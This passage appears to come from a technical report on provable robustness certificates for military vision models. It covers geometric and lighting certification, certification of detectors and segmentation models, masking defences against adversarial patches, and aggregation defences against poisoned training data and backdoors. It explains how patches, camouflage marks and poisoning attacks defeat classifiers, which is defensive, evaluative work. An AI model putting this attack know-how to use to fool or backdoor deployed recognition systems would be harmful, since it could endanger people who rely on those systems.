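DoD Manual 5000.101 already directs test organisations to seek access to a model's architecture and trained parameters. A government laboratory that wants to repeat a certificate needs considerably more:

- the final model file, after quantizing and compiling, with a cryptographic hash that reveals any later change;
- the code that prepares each image, including the scale of the pixel values;
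- every certified input, label, norm and limit in a standard format;
- the verifier's exact version, settings and time limits, with the licences to run it;
- the numerical precision, batch size, software versions and processor of the fielded system;
- for smoothing, the code that generates the noise, the random seeds and the vote counts;
- proof files and an independent checker, if the verifier can produce proofs.

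The standard format matters because tools can read the same file differently. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original format, VNN-LIB 1.0, had no well-defined syntax, and each tool accepted a slightly different version. The 2026 replacement has a formal grammar and ready-made software to read it. The organizers have also published their evaluation platform, which runs on a laboratory's own server and so would suit one that cannot send a classified model to a commercial cloud.

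Licences can be an obstacle. In 2026, α,β-CROWN needed a commercial solver for some benchmarks, CORA and NNV needed MATLAB, and PyRAT was closed source. A laboratory can run a second verifier to catch errors in the first, but the two should not rely on the same solver. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use Gurobi, for example, so a fault in Gurobi could cause errors in both.

For smoothing, the laboratory can replay the contractor's seeds to confirm the reported vote counts, then draw fresh noise to check that the contractor did not select a favourable run. With any method, it should also run the test images on the fielded device, at the batch size used in service, and compare the labels with those from the certified model.

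## Can robustness to rotation, lighting and blur be certified?

The certificates described so far cover small changes to pixel values. A camera that tilts by a few degrees, or a cloud that dims the scene, changes most of the values, and the overall change is far larger than a certified ℓp radius allows. Suppose a sharp black-to-white edge runs the full height of a 224 by 224 colour image. Moving it sideways by one pixel changes 672 values from 0 to 1, which has an ℓ2 size of about 26. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of its range has an ℓ2 size of about 39. Both are far larger than 3.0, the largest ImageNet radius reported above.

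Certifying a much larger radius does not work. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, the permitted set around every image includes the same uniform grey picture, so a classifier could be certified for only one class. Researchers instead limit the parameter that describes the change. A rotation has a single parameter, its angle, so the guarantee is that the label stays the same for every angle up to, for example, 10 degrees.

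### Brightness by hand

Suppose a simple infrared classifier reports a vehicle when an engine pixel x₁ is more than 0.2 brighter than a background pixel x₂. The margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, which is 0.1 when x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.4. Under an ℓ∞ limit ε, an attacker can lower x₁ and raise x₂ by ε each, which reduces the margin to 0.1 − 2ε, so no method can certify a limit of 0.05 or more. A brightness shift b adds b to both pixels, so the margin stays at 0.1.

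A verifier that uses intervals misses this at first. For shifts between −0.2 and 0.2, it bounds x₁ below by 0.5 and x₂ above by 0.6, which gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the margin. Splitting the range into five pieces of width 0.08 raises the lower bound to 0.02 in each piece, and the five proofs together cover the whole range. A verifier that uses linear formulas doesn't need to split the range, because b cancels when 0.4 + b is subtracted from 0.7 + b.

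A real sensor saturates, recording anything above 1 as 1. Here x₁ stops rising at a shift of 0.3 while x₂ keeps rising, and the margin reaches zero at 0.4. For negative shifts, the margin reaches zero at −0.5.

Randomized smoothing can also randomize the parameter itself, here the brightness shift b. The system gives each copy of the image one random shift, instead of separate noise on every value, and takes a vote across the copies. The usual radius formula then applies to b, so with σ = 0.4 a vote share above 84.1 percent certifies every shift up to 0.4. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certified 70.0 percent of ImageNet images this way for shifts of up to 40 percent of the range. The same model labels 72.2 percent correctly without any shift.

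The proof requires two successive brightness shifts to have the same effect as a single shift by their sum, and saturation breaks that rule. If pixel values are capped at 1, brightening a value of 0.7 by 0.5 and then darkening it by 0.5 gives 0.5 instead of 0.7. Li and colleagues leave saturation out of their formula, so their guarantee applies to a real camera only for shifts that saturate no pixel. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) includes saturation in its formula.

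### Linear bounds on a rotated image

To rotate an image, software finds where each new pixel lies in the original and blends the four nearest values, a step called interpolation. As the angle grows, each pixel's value follows an irregular curve. Computing intervals step by step loses precision at every step, so *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) treats the whole calculation as one function of the angle. Its tool, DeepG, encloses each pixel's curve between two straight lines.

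Balunović and colleagues work through the lower line for one pixel of a handwritten digit, with angles φ from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees):

1. They rotate the image to five angles between 0.1 and 0.7 radians. The pixel's values fall from 0.98 to 0.44.
2. They fit the closest line that stays below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
3. The curve may dip below the line between the samples. A limit on how fast the value can change with the angle shows that it dips by no more than 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02.
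4. They lower the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid bound at every angle in the range.

The lines for all the pixels define a region that contains every rotated image, and an ordinary verifier then checks the network over that region.

DeepG is slow. In *Certified geometric robustness*, a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it as Super-DeepG to run on a GPU. They proved that the best line in step 2 always touches one of the samples, so the tool can compare such lines directly instead of calling an optimization solver. In step 3, an even grid replaces a search that had to run one stage at a time. For rotations of up to 10 degrees either way on CIFAR-10, both tools certified 65 of 100 images, but the time per image fell from about 40 minutes to 7.6 seconds. Part of that gain comes from the hardware, because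 DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

Lines fit a curve better over a short range, so these tools also split the range of angles. Yang and colleagues' verifier uses only intervals but splits the range very finely. It divides the same 20-degree range into 100,000 pieces, takes about a second per image and certifies 63.2 percent on a network they trained to suit it. On the network without that training, it never certified more than 23 percent, however finely it split the range. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead encloses the curve between bent lines, which fit more tightly but take longer to verify.

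The largest images in Super-DeepG's tests come from TinyImageNet and measure 64 by 64 pixels. Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 of these images as robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network with no training for rotation.

### Changes that do not add up

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) extended smoothing from pixel values to parameters such as the rotation angle. One problem was that rotations of stored images do not add up exactly. Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice interpolates it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single rotation of 30 degrees.

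Li and colleagues therefore separate changes that compose exactly from those that do not. Brightness, contrast, whole-pixel shifts and Gaussian blur compose exactly. For example, applying two Gaussian blurs with squared widths of 4 and 5 is the same as applying one with a squared width of 9. For these changes, the system can apply random amounts of the change itself and take a vote among the resulting predictions.

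For rotation and scaling, they return to ordinary pixel noise and add a bound on the interpolation error:

1. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles.
2. They certify an ℓ2 radius around each rotated copy in the usual way.
3. They calculate a limit M on how far the image at any angle in between can lie from the nearest copy.
4. If M is smaller than every radius in step 2, the label is constant over the whole range.

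The angles have to be very close together. If the sharp edge described earlier runs through the centre of the image, a rotation of only 0.017 degrees moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. With certified radii of 0.5, covering rotations of up to 30 degrees either way would take about 1,750 rotated copies, each with its own vote. Li and colleagues report certification times of roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

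The table gives their ImageNet results on 500 images, with α = 0.001. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search for the worst parameters.

| Change | Range | Certified accuracy | Same model, attacked | Undefended model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast | ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | width up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
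| Shift | up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Blur, shift, brightness and contrast | width 3.2 pixels, 10 pixels, ±20% each | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |

For brightness and blur, the certified model is far better than the undefended one, and its proven accuracy is close to its measured accuracy under attack. For rotation, the two models do about equally well under attack, and for scaling the undefended model is 13 points better. The heavy pixel noise explains much of the certified model's weaker showing on rotation and scaling. The model certified for rotation labels only 46.2 percent of unrotated images correctly, compared with 74.4 percent for the undefended model. A buyer who required such a rotation certificate would get a proof, but would lose 28 points of accuracy on unrotated images and gain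 almost no accuracy under attack.

### Camera motion in three dimensions

Rotating a stored image imitates a camera that rolls about its line of sight. When a camera turns sideways or moves, the perspective changes too. For a flat surface, an exact formula called a homography gives the new position of every point. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extend the DeepG approach to homographies in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. They express each pixel's value as a function of the camera's position and angles, bound it with piecewise linear functions and pass the result to a verifier. The limits on the camera's position and angles are therefore in metres and degrees.

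If the camera turns without changing position, the formula holds for any scene. If it changes position, the scene has to be nearly flat, like a runway or road sign and unlike a vehicle among trees, because near objects shift more than distant ones and can hide what is behind them. Earlier smoothing methods by Hanjiang Hu and colleagues handle camera motion without this restriction, but Durand and colleagues point out that they need a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

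The certified ranges are small. On handwritten digits, the share of images certified against a sideways turn falls from 76 percent at 1 degree to 25 percent at 5 degrees and zero at 10. On networks that read traffic signs, the method certified nothing at 5 degrees or 1 metre, though 178 of the cases ran out of time. Durand, of the aircraft maker Joby Aviation, and his colleagues also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified it on 16 percent of test images for movements of 10 centimetres and on 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres a second covers 10 centimetres in about 1.4 milliseconds. The developers had not trained this network for robustness, so doing that may improve the result.

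*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similarly steep decline for shear, a simpler change that slants the picture. A classifier was certified on 76 of 100 images against a small shear, but on only 4 of 100 when the maximum shear was doubled. A certificate for half the required range is therefore weak evidence of robustness across the full range.

### Weather, shadow and learned generators

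No short formula describes fog, snow or moving shadows. *GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to such changes by training a network to imitate them. It matches TSS on Gaussian blur and shifts, but its certified accuracy is lower for other kinds of blur and for pixelation. The supplier has to bound the difference between the imitation and the real change, or the certificate covers only the imitation.

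Other methods use an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and certify a range of those numbers. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as the usual approach for weather and proposes text prompts as a substitute. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies Gaussian smoothing to a generator's inputs and reports a radius in the generator's units, which a buyer cannot convert into metres of visibility. The proof also applies to real fog only if the generator can produce similar images within the certified range, and only field images can test that.

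*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) starts from sample images of one scene under different conditions and certifies every weighted average of them, so it does not need a generator. These averages can represent a gradual change in light or dust on the lens, but not a change of viewpoint. They also represent shadows poorly, because averaging two photographs with the shadow in different places gives two faint shadows instead of one in between.

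Certificates for simple image changes may not carry over to real weather. Li and colleagues tested their model, certified against combined changes in blur, shift, brightness and contrast, on ImageNet-C, a set of images with simulated fog, snow, frost and other distortions. At the highest severity, it labelled 21.9 percent of images correctly, compared with 18.3 percent for an undefended model and 25.7 percent for a model trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each training image. The AugMix model had no certified accuracy against the four changes combined.

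### Operating envelopes and parameter sweeps

An operating envelope, called an operational design domain in aviation and vehicle engineering, is the set of conditions in which a system has to work. A parameter certificate fits the envelope best when the envelope is already defined by the same parameter, such as sensor gain, focus error or the roll of a camera pointing straight down at flat ground. Even then, a digitally rotated image can differ from what the camera would capture. Rotating a stored image leaves empty corners, which most software fills with black, while a real camera sees more of the scene there. Li and colleagues black out everything outside a central circle, so a supplier would have to use the same mask in the fielded system.

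Separate certificates for 10 degrees of roll and 20 percent of brightness do not cover both changes together. Certifying them together is slow for tools that split each range into pieces. With ten sample points per range, Super-DeepG takes 1.9 seconds to check 20 pieces of a rotation. If each of three parameters needed 20 pieces, the 8,000 combinations would take about 13 minutes per image at that rate. A fourth parameter split the same way would raise this to more than four hours. Smoothing avoids this growth when the combined changes still compose exactly, but certified accuracy falls even with narrower ranges, as the last row of the table shows.

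A parameter sweep takes much less computation. Testers can rotate an image from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of 0.1 and run the network 201 times, which takes about a second at 5 milliseconds a pass. The sweep finds failures and shows the angle at which each begins, but it proves nothing about the angles between steps. Whole-pixel shifts have no intermediate values, so a complete sweep of them is a proof. Testing every such shift of up to 100 pixels requires 31,417 runs, which take about two and a half minutes per image.

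When an attack varies only one parameter, such as the angle of rotation, random trials lower accuracy almost as much as a deliberate search. Random rotations reduced the undefended ImageNet model to 40.0 percent accuracy, and the stronger attacks reduced it to 37.0 percent. The difference can be larger when an attack combines changes. On CIFAR-10, random changes to brightness and contrast reduced an undefended model to 21.0 percent accuracy, and the stronger attacks reduced it to 9.6 percent.

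Testers can also vary rotation, blur and lighting with the real equipment by turning the camera on a mount, defocusing the lens or photographing a parked vehicle every half hour as its shadow moves. These trials include the effects of saturation, parallax and weather, which most of the certificates don't cover.

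## Can detectors, segmentation models and trackers be certified?

Nearly all the certificates described so far protect one label for a whole image. Many military systems instead have to find every vehicle in a frame, outline it and follow it from one frame to the next, and an attacker can disrupt any of those steps. The buyer of such a system first has to decide which part of the output must not change.

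An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A supplier could guarantee that some box still covers at least part of an object, that a box overlaps the true one by a stated amount, that the box keeps its class, or that no false boxes appear. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Tests often count a detection as correct if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so its certificate can list the pixels that keep their labels. For a tracker, a supplier would guarantee that it neither loses an object nor switches to another one.

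The supplier has to prove most of these properties separately. For example, a certificate that the detector will still draw a box around a tank does not rule out an attack that makes it detect ten false tanks around the real one.

### Median smoothing for boxes

Randomized smoothing takes a vote among the labels predicted for noisy copies of an image, but a detector's bounding boxes are defined by numeric coordinates. Averaging each coordinate over the noisy copies gives a weak guarantee, because a few extreme values can shift the average a lot. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the median.

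Under an attack of ℓ2 size ε, the median stays between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the values from the unattacked image. The paper's experiments used ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. As with labels, the bound holds because an attack of that size can change the share of copies on one side of a threshold only so much. It can raise the share whose left edge falls below a given position from 7.5 percent to at most 50 percent.

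Suppose noise makes each edge of a vehicle's box vary in a bell curve around its true position, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. An attack can move each edge of the median box by up to 7.2 pixels. If the true box is 60 by 40 pixels, the worst attack moves all four edges inwards and leaves a box of 45.6 by 25.6 pixels. The IoU is then 0.49, so the certificate fails at a threshold of 0.5. With the same variation, a box of 120 by 80 pixels keeps an IoU of at least 0.72. Small or distant vehicles are therefore harder to certify.

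A detector also returns its boxes as a list of varying length in no fixed order, so the system has to match boxes that belong to the same object across noisy copies of the image. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by class and by position in a three-by-three grid, then sort each group by location. Any mismatch spreads the values out and weakens the certificate.

Tests of the method used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. They measured average precision, which combines the share of reported boxes that are correct with the share of objects found. The YOLOv3 detector scored 48.66 percent on its own and 32.04 percent after smoothing, but its certified score was 4.18 percent. Two other detectors had certified scores below 2 percent. The certified score accounts for false boxes by counting the largest number of boxes an attack could produce.

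Chiang and colleagues also attacked the smoothed detector and reduced the share of objects it detected by only 1.1 percent, which they take as a sign that the certificate is loose. But the attack used only 20 steps and five noisy copies per gradient estimate, so a stronger one might have done more damage. The certified score is low even though it covers only tiny changes. An ℓ2 change of 0.36, spread evenly over a 640 by 480 colour image, alters each value by about a tenth of a grey level. Each image took 2,000 passes through the detector, or ten seconds at 5 milliseconds a pass.

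### A vote for every pixel

A segmentation model gives a separate answer for each pixel, and a tester who treated the whole map of labels as one answer would almost never see the same answer twice under noise. SegCertify, from Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, certifies each pixel separately and abstains on the unstable ones:

1. As in ordinary smoothing, it guesses each pixel's leading class from a few noisy copies, here ten, and counts the votes for that class among 100 fresh ones.
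2. It tests whether the class's true share of the vote at each pixel exceeds a threshold τ, such as 75 percent.
3. It corrects for the number of tests and abstains on every pixel that fails.

The remaining pixels keep their labels under any change to the image with an ℓ2 norm of at most σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

The risk of error adds up over pixels as it does over the images in a test set, and an image from the Cityscapes street-scene dataset has about 2.1 million pixels. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of pixels. With an α of 0.001, this raises the votes a pixel needs from 89 out of 100 to 98. Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which starts with the pixels with the strongest evidence and relaxes the requirement as they pass. Once about 77 percent of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough for the next ones. With either correction,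 the chance of any false certificate in the image is at most 0.1 percent. A buyer who can tolerate a few wrong pixels could accept a weaker correction that limits only the chance of k or more errors.

The table gives results on 100 images from Cityscapes and 100 from Pascal Context, a more varied set with 59 classes. Mean IoU is the overlap between predicted and true regions for each class, averaged over the classes.

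| Test set and model | ℓ2 radius | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary | None | 97% | 0.81 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Cityscapes, SegCertify | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| Cityscapes, SegCertify at quarter scale | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 |
| Pascal Context, ordinary | None | 77% | 0.42 | 0% | 0.2 |
| Pascal Context, SegCertify | 0.17 | 55% | 0.22 | 22% | 19 |
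| Pascal Context, SegCertify at quarter scale | 0.41 | 29% | 0.01 | 30% | 34 |

These results are much closer to ordinary performance than those for detectors, but pixel accuracy overstates how good they are. Large areas such as road and sky dominate pixel accuracy, while mean IoU gives every class equal weight. The steeper fall in mean IoU suggests that rarer classes are affected most, and a military target is usually rare in its scene. Fischer and colleagues also found that the model abstains where different classes meet. A distant vehicle that covers eight by eight pixels has 28 of its 64 pixels on the border. The radius is also tiny, since a change of 0.17 spread evenly over a Cityscapes image alters each value by less than 0.02 of a grey level.

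SegCertify also works on point clouds, the sets of 3D positions produced by laser scanners (lidar). On computer models of everyday objects, it labelled 62 percent of points correctly at a radius of 0.17 and abstained on 32 percent, while an ordinary model labelled 90 percent correctly. The software scales each object so that its farthest point is at distance 1 from the centre, which allows the radius to be converted into a physical distance. For a vehicle whose farthest point is 4 metres from its centre, the certificate would still hold if an attacker moved one point by up to 67 centimetres or all 2,048 points by up to 1.5 centimetres each. It does not cover an attacker who adds or removes points.

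### Tracks and fused sensors

A tracker typically links detections in successive frames and drops a track after a set number of consecutive misses, say five. If the supplier can certify detection in at least one of every five consecutive frames, no attack within the threat model can cause five misses in a row. The track could still jump to a decoy or a false box, so a full certificate would also have to cover the linking step.

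*TrajRS* (2026) applies smoothing to a related task, predicting where a pedestrian will walk. It adds noise to the predictor's input and checks whether at least half of the noisy runs give a prediction within a distance s of the true path. If the predictor offers several paths, one version of the certificate requires only the best of them to be within s, and a stricter version requires all of them to be. Both versions use the true path, so an evaluator can compute them on recorded data, but a fielded system cannot, because the pedestrian has not yet walked that path.

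Combining sensors can strengthen a certificate. *COMMIT* (2024) certifies the robustness of camera-lidar detectors to physical changes such as rotation and calculates a lower bound on each box's IoU. It reports a 53.23 percent improvement in certified robustness against rotation over single-sensor models.

A buyer should not expect the same gain against an attacker who controls one of the sensors, because the result depends on how the system combines their detections. If the system reports an object when either sensor detects it, a certificate on one sensor is enough to ensure that a real vehicle is reported, but the system also reports a false vehicle that appears on either sensor. If both sensors must agree, an enemy can hide a vehicle by fooling only one.

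### How masking removes a patch

An adversarial patch is a visible, localized pattern that an attacker places in a scene to mislead a model. It is closer to painted or printed camouflage than any other threat that researchers have certified against. A patch certificate covers any change within an area of limited size, so the buyer does not have to predict how the printed pattern will look in different light.

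The best-known defence for image classifiers comes from Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*. It covers parts of the image with blank masks until one of them hides the patch. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of up to 32 by 32, about 2 percent of the image, PatchCleanser uses 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64. They start at most 33 pixels apart, so at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. The system then works in two rounds:

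1. It classifies the image 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, leaves it in place and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 results agree with the minority label, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

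To certify an unaltered image with a known label, the evaluator classifies it under every pair of masks. If every result is correct, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label. The proof covers the three ways in which it can return one:

- The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, because one mask hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
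- The system cannot return a wrong majority label, because the correct label would then be in the minority. The mask that hides the patch would give that label with every second mask, so the system would already have returned it.

The proof applies to any classifier, uses no random sampling and has no error probability α. The results below are for a vision transformer that scores 84.8 percent on ImageNet without the defence.

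| Patch, as a share of the image | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 by 64 pixels) | Above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 by 112 pixels) | Above 80% | 20.5% |

The best earlier method certified 26.0 percent of images against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, and was much less accurate than PatchCleanser on unattacked images. Unlike most of the certified models in earlier sections, PatchCleanser loses almost no accuracy on unattacked images, because the classifier usually recognises an object even when part of the image is blanked out.

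It is slower, however. One image took about 0.67 seconds on a single graphics card, as long as 20 frames of video. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3 percent. These times are averages on unattacked images, most of which need few second-round checks. A patch can force up to 1,296 passes instead of 36, which at 5 milliseconds a pass would take 6.5 seconds instead of 0.18. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant that is much faster in the worst case, with some loss of ordinary accuracy.

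A defence that only has to detect a patch has an easier task. Minority Reports, an earlier masking method, reached a certified rate of 74.3 percent against a 2 percent patch in the same experiments, but an attacker can make it raise an alarm on every image.

Researchers have continued to develop masking. *PatchCURE* (2023) applies masks to values inside the network as well as to the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give one image several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the leading defence for single labels. PatchCleanser's certificates require a clean image with a known label, which a system in the field does not have. *MRCert* (2026) therefore tries to certify images that already contain a patch.

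### Objects hidden by a patch

A patch on or near a vehicle can make a detector miss the vehicle. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) defends against this by masking large parts of the image. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then does the reverse. This gives 120 masked images, plus the original. Any line that does not cross the patch gives one masked image without the patch.

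The same vehicle may appear in many of these images, so the system has to remove duplicates without letting the attacker remove real detections. It discards a box from a masked image only if a box of the same class from the full image covers more than 60 percent of its area, and it merges the boxes that remain. A false box can therefore replace a real one only by covering most of it. If a masked image shows the left half of a truck and the detector draws a box exactly around that half, any box that replaces it must cover more than 60 percent of the half, which is more than 30 percent of the whole truck.

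The table gives certified recall for one square patch that covers 1 percent of the image. Certified recall is the share of all objects that ObjectSeeker provably still detects with the correct class. VOC is a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. At the settings used, the detectors find 80 percent of objects on VOC and 60 percent on COCO without an attack.

| Test set | Detector | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
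|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Swin | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| VOC | YOLOR | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO | Swin | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |
| COCO | YOLOR | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

Ordinary average precision falls by only about one point. The last column matters most for camouflage, since an enemy can paint its own vehicles. By default, ObjectSeeker counts an object as detected if a box of the right class covers any part of it, and the box may be far larger than the object. The guarantee is therefore enough to alert an operator but not to aim a weapon. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, certified recall for patches on the object dropped sharply. ObjectSeeker also does nothing to stop a patch from creating false objects.

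Eight graphics cards and further software improvements cut the time per image on VOC to 40 milliseconds, or 25 frames a second. A ground station might be able to run eight cards, but a small drone could not.

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that uses masks to protect segmentation models without retraining them. On ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes, the method certifies an average of 46 percent of pixel predictions against a patch that covers 0.5 percent of the image. If the system only has to detect the attack, the method certifies 63 percent against a patch that covers 1 percent. Both percentages count all certified predictions, including any that are wrong.

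### The patch that the supplier assumed

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) objects that certified defences need strict assumptions about the attacker and depend on a preset size and number of patches. This criticism applies only partly to ObjectSeeker, which uses the same masks whatever the patch, but the evaluator still has to specify the patch's size, shape and number to compute a certificate. PatchCleanser needs the size and shape in deployment too, because they determine its masks.

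A patch can defeat masks that don't fit its shape. A stripe two pixels high across a 224 by 224 image covers less than 1 percent of it, but no 64 by 64 mask can hide it. To cover every rectangle of up to 1 percent of the image, PatchCleanser needs masks based on six shapes, and certified accuracy falls from 68.2 percent for a square to 49.8 percent on a sample of 500 images. Certified accuracy is 45.8 percent for two square patches of 1 percent each, compared with 63.2 percent for a single patch of 2 percent. ObjectSeeker blanks out one side of a single line, so it cannot remove patches on both sides of a vehicle and leave the vehicle visible.

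The size of a patch in the image also depends on distance. A painted panel that fills 2 percent of the frame at 400 metres fills 8 percent at 200 metres, and the guarantee from masks designed for 2 percent no longer holds. If the software first crops the image to the vehicle, a panel that covers a quarter of the vehicle's visible side takes up about a quarter of the crop at any distance. Against a square patch of that size, PatchCleanser certified only 20.5 percent of ImageNet images. When paint or netting covers the whole vehicle, a mask that hides the pattern also hides the vehicle, so no masking defence can help.

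Every patch result above comes from ordinary photographs, and the same percentages would mean something different in overhead images. In a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel frame at 30 centimetres per pixel, a tank 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels. A patch covering 1 percent of the frame would be about 102 pixels wide and would hide the tank completely, so the contract should state the patch size in metres or as a share of the vehicle. ObjectSeeker's 30 lines would be about 34 pixels apart in this frame. About one tank in five would lie entirely between lines, and any mask that removed a patch on such a tank would remove the tank too. A line every three pixels would solve this but require more than 1,300 masked images per frame, and the detector would still have to recognise a tank from the few pixels left.

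## Can a buyer get a guarantee against poisoned training data or a backdoor?

The certificates covered so far apply to a finished model and a limited change to its input. A certificate against data poisoning guarantees that the model's output on a given input is the same as it would have been with clean data, as long as the attacker added, removed or altered no more than a certain number of training examples. Most of these certificates allow the poisoned examples to contain anything, so they need no norm or radius.

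The DoD manual requires live-fire tests to include poisoning. An enemy can attempt it without breaking into a computer, because camouflage and deception can also poison training data, as the National Academies point out. An army that expects drones to film its exercises could paint the same small mark on every decoy. A model trained on the footage might then learn to label anything with that mark as a decoy, including a real tank.

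### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training example by letting only one model see it. Their method, DPA, works as follows:

1. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, assigns the example to one of k groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. In service, all k models classify the input, and the class with the most votes wins.

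Adding or removing one example changes one group and so at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the leader and n₂ for the runner-up, the label stays the same after up to (n₁ − n₂)/2 insertions or deletions, rounded down. For a vote of 620 to 300, that is 160 insertions or deletions, or 159 if a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the new version may land in a different group, so the same vote guarantees the label against only 80 altered examples.

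The hash must depend only on the example. If the developer assigned examples to groups by their position in a file, inserting one example could move every later one into a different group. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group and fix the random seed.

The buyer doesn't need to see the clean data, because the proof can start from the delivered training set as well as from the clean one. If the delivered models vote 620 to 300, no training set within 160 insertions or deletions of the delivered one, including the clean set, would have produced a different label. The proof also holds for an input that carries a backdoor trigger of any size. The marked image gets the label that clean training would have given it, so the protection assumes that the trigger would not fool a cleanly trained model, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against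 Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes.

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50 percent.

| Training set | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
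| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Using more models raises the maximum number of poisoned training examples DPA can certify against, which is k/2 for k models, but leaves each model with less data. Doubling the number of traffic-sign models left each with about nine images per class instead of 18, and the accuracy of the vote fell by 33 percentage points. A contractor with a few thousand labelled pictures of armoured vehicles would face the same problem.

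The CIFAR-10 guarantee is also small compared with known attacks. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller et al., 2024) cites an attack that made models misclassify chosen inputs by poisoning 1 percent of the training data. On CIFAR-10 that would be 500 images, while the DPA guarantee covers nine. One supplier of drone footage could insert far more than nine frames in a single flight. A developer could hash each image's source instead, so that all images from one flight or one supplier go to the same model. The certificate would then cover a number of corrupted sources instead of corrupted images, provided that nobody could forge the record of where each image came from.

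Training many models is fairly quick because each uses little data. From the published times, training the 50 CIFAR-10 models takes about 75 minutes on one graphics card, and training the 1,200 MNIST models takes under seven hours. Delay in service is a bigger problem, because the system has to run every model for each decision. At 5 milliseconds per model, 50 models take a quarter of a second and 1,200 take six seconds.

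### Overlapping groups, random bags and noise

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get a larger guarantee from the same data by letting the models' training sets overlap. They split the data into k × d small groups and give each group to d of k × d models, so each model still sees 1/k of the data. A poisoned example now reaches d models, but the proof can use how those models vote, since a model that already votes for the runner-up can't reduce the lead any further.

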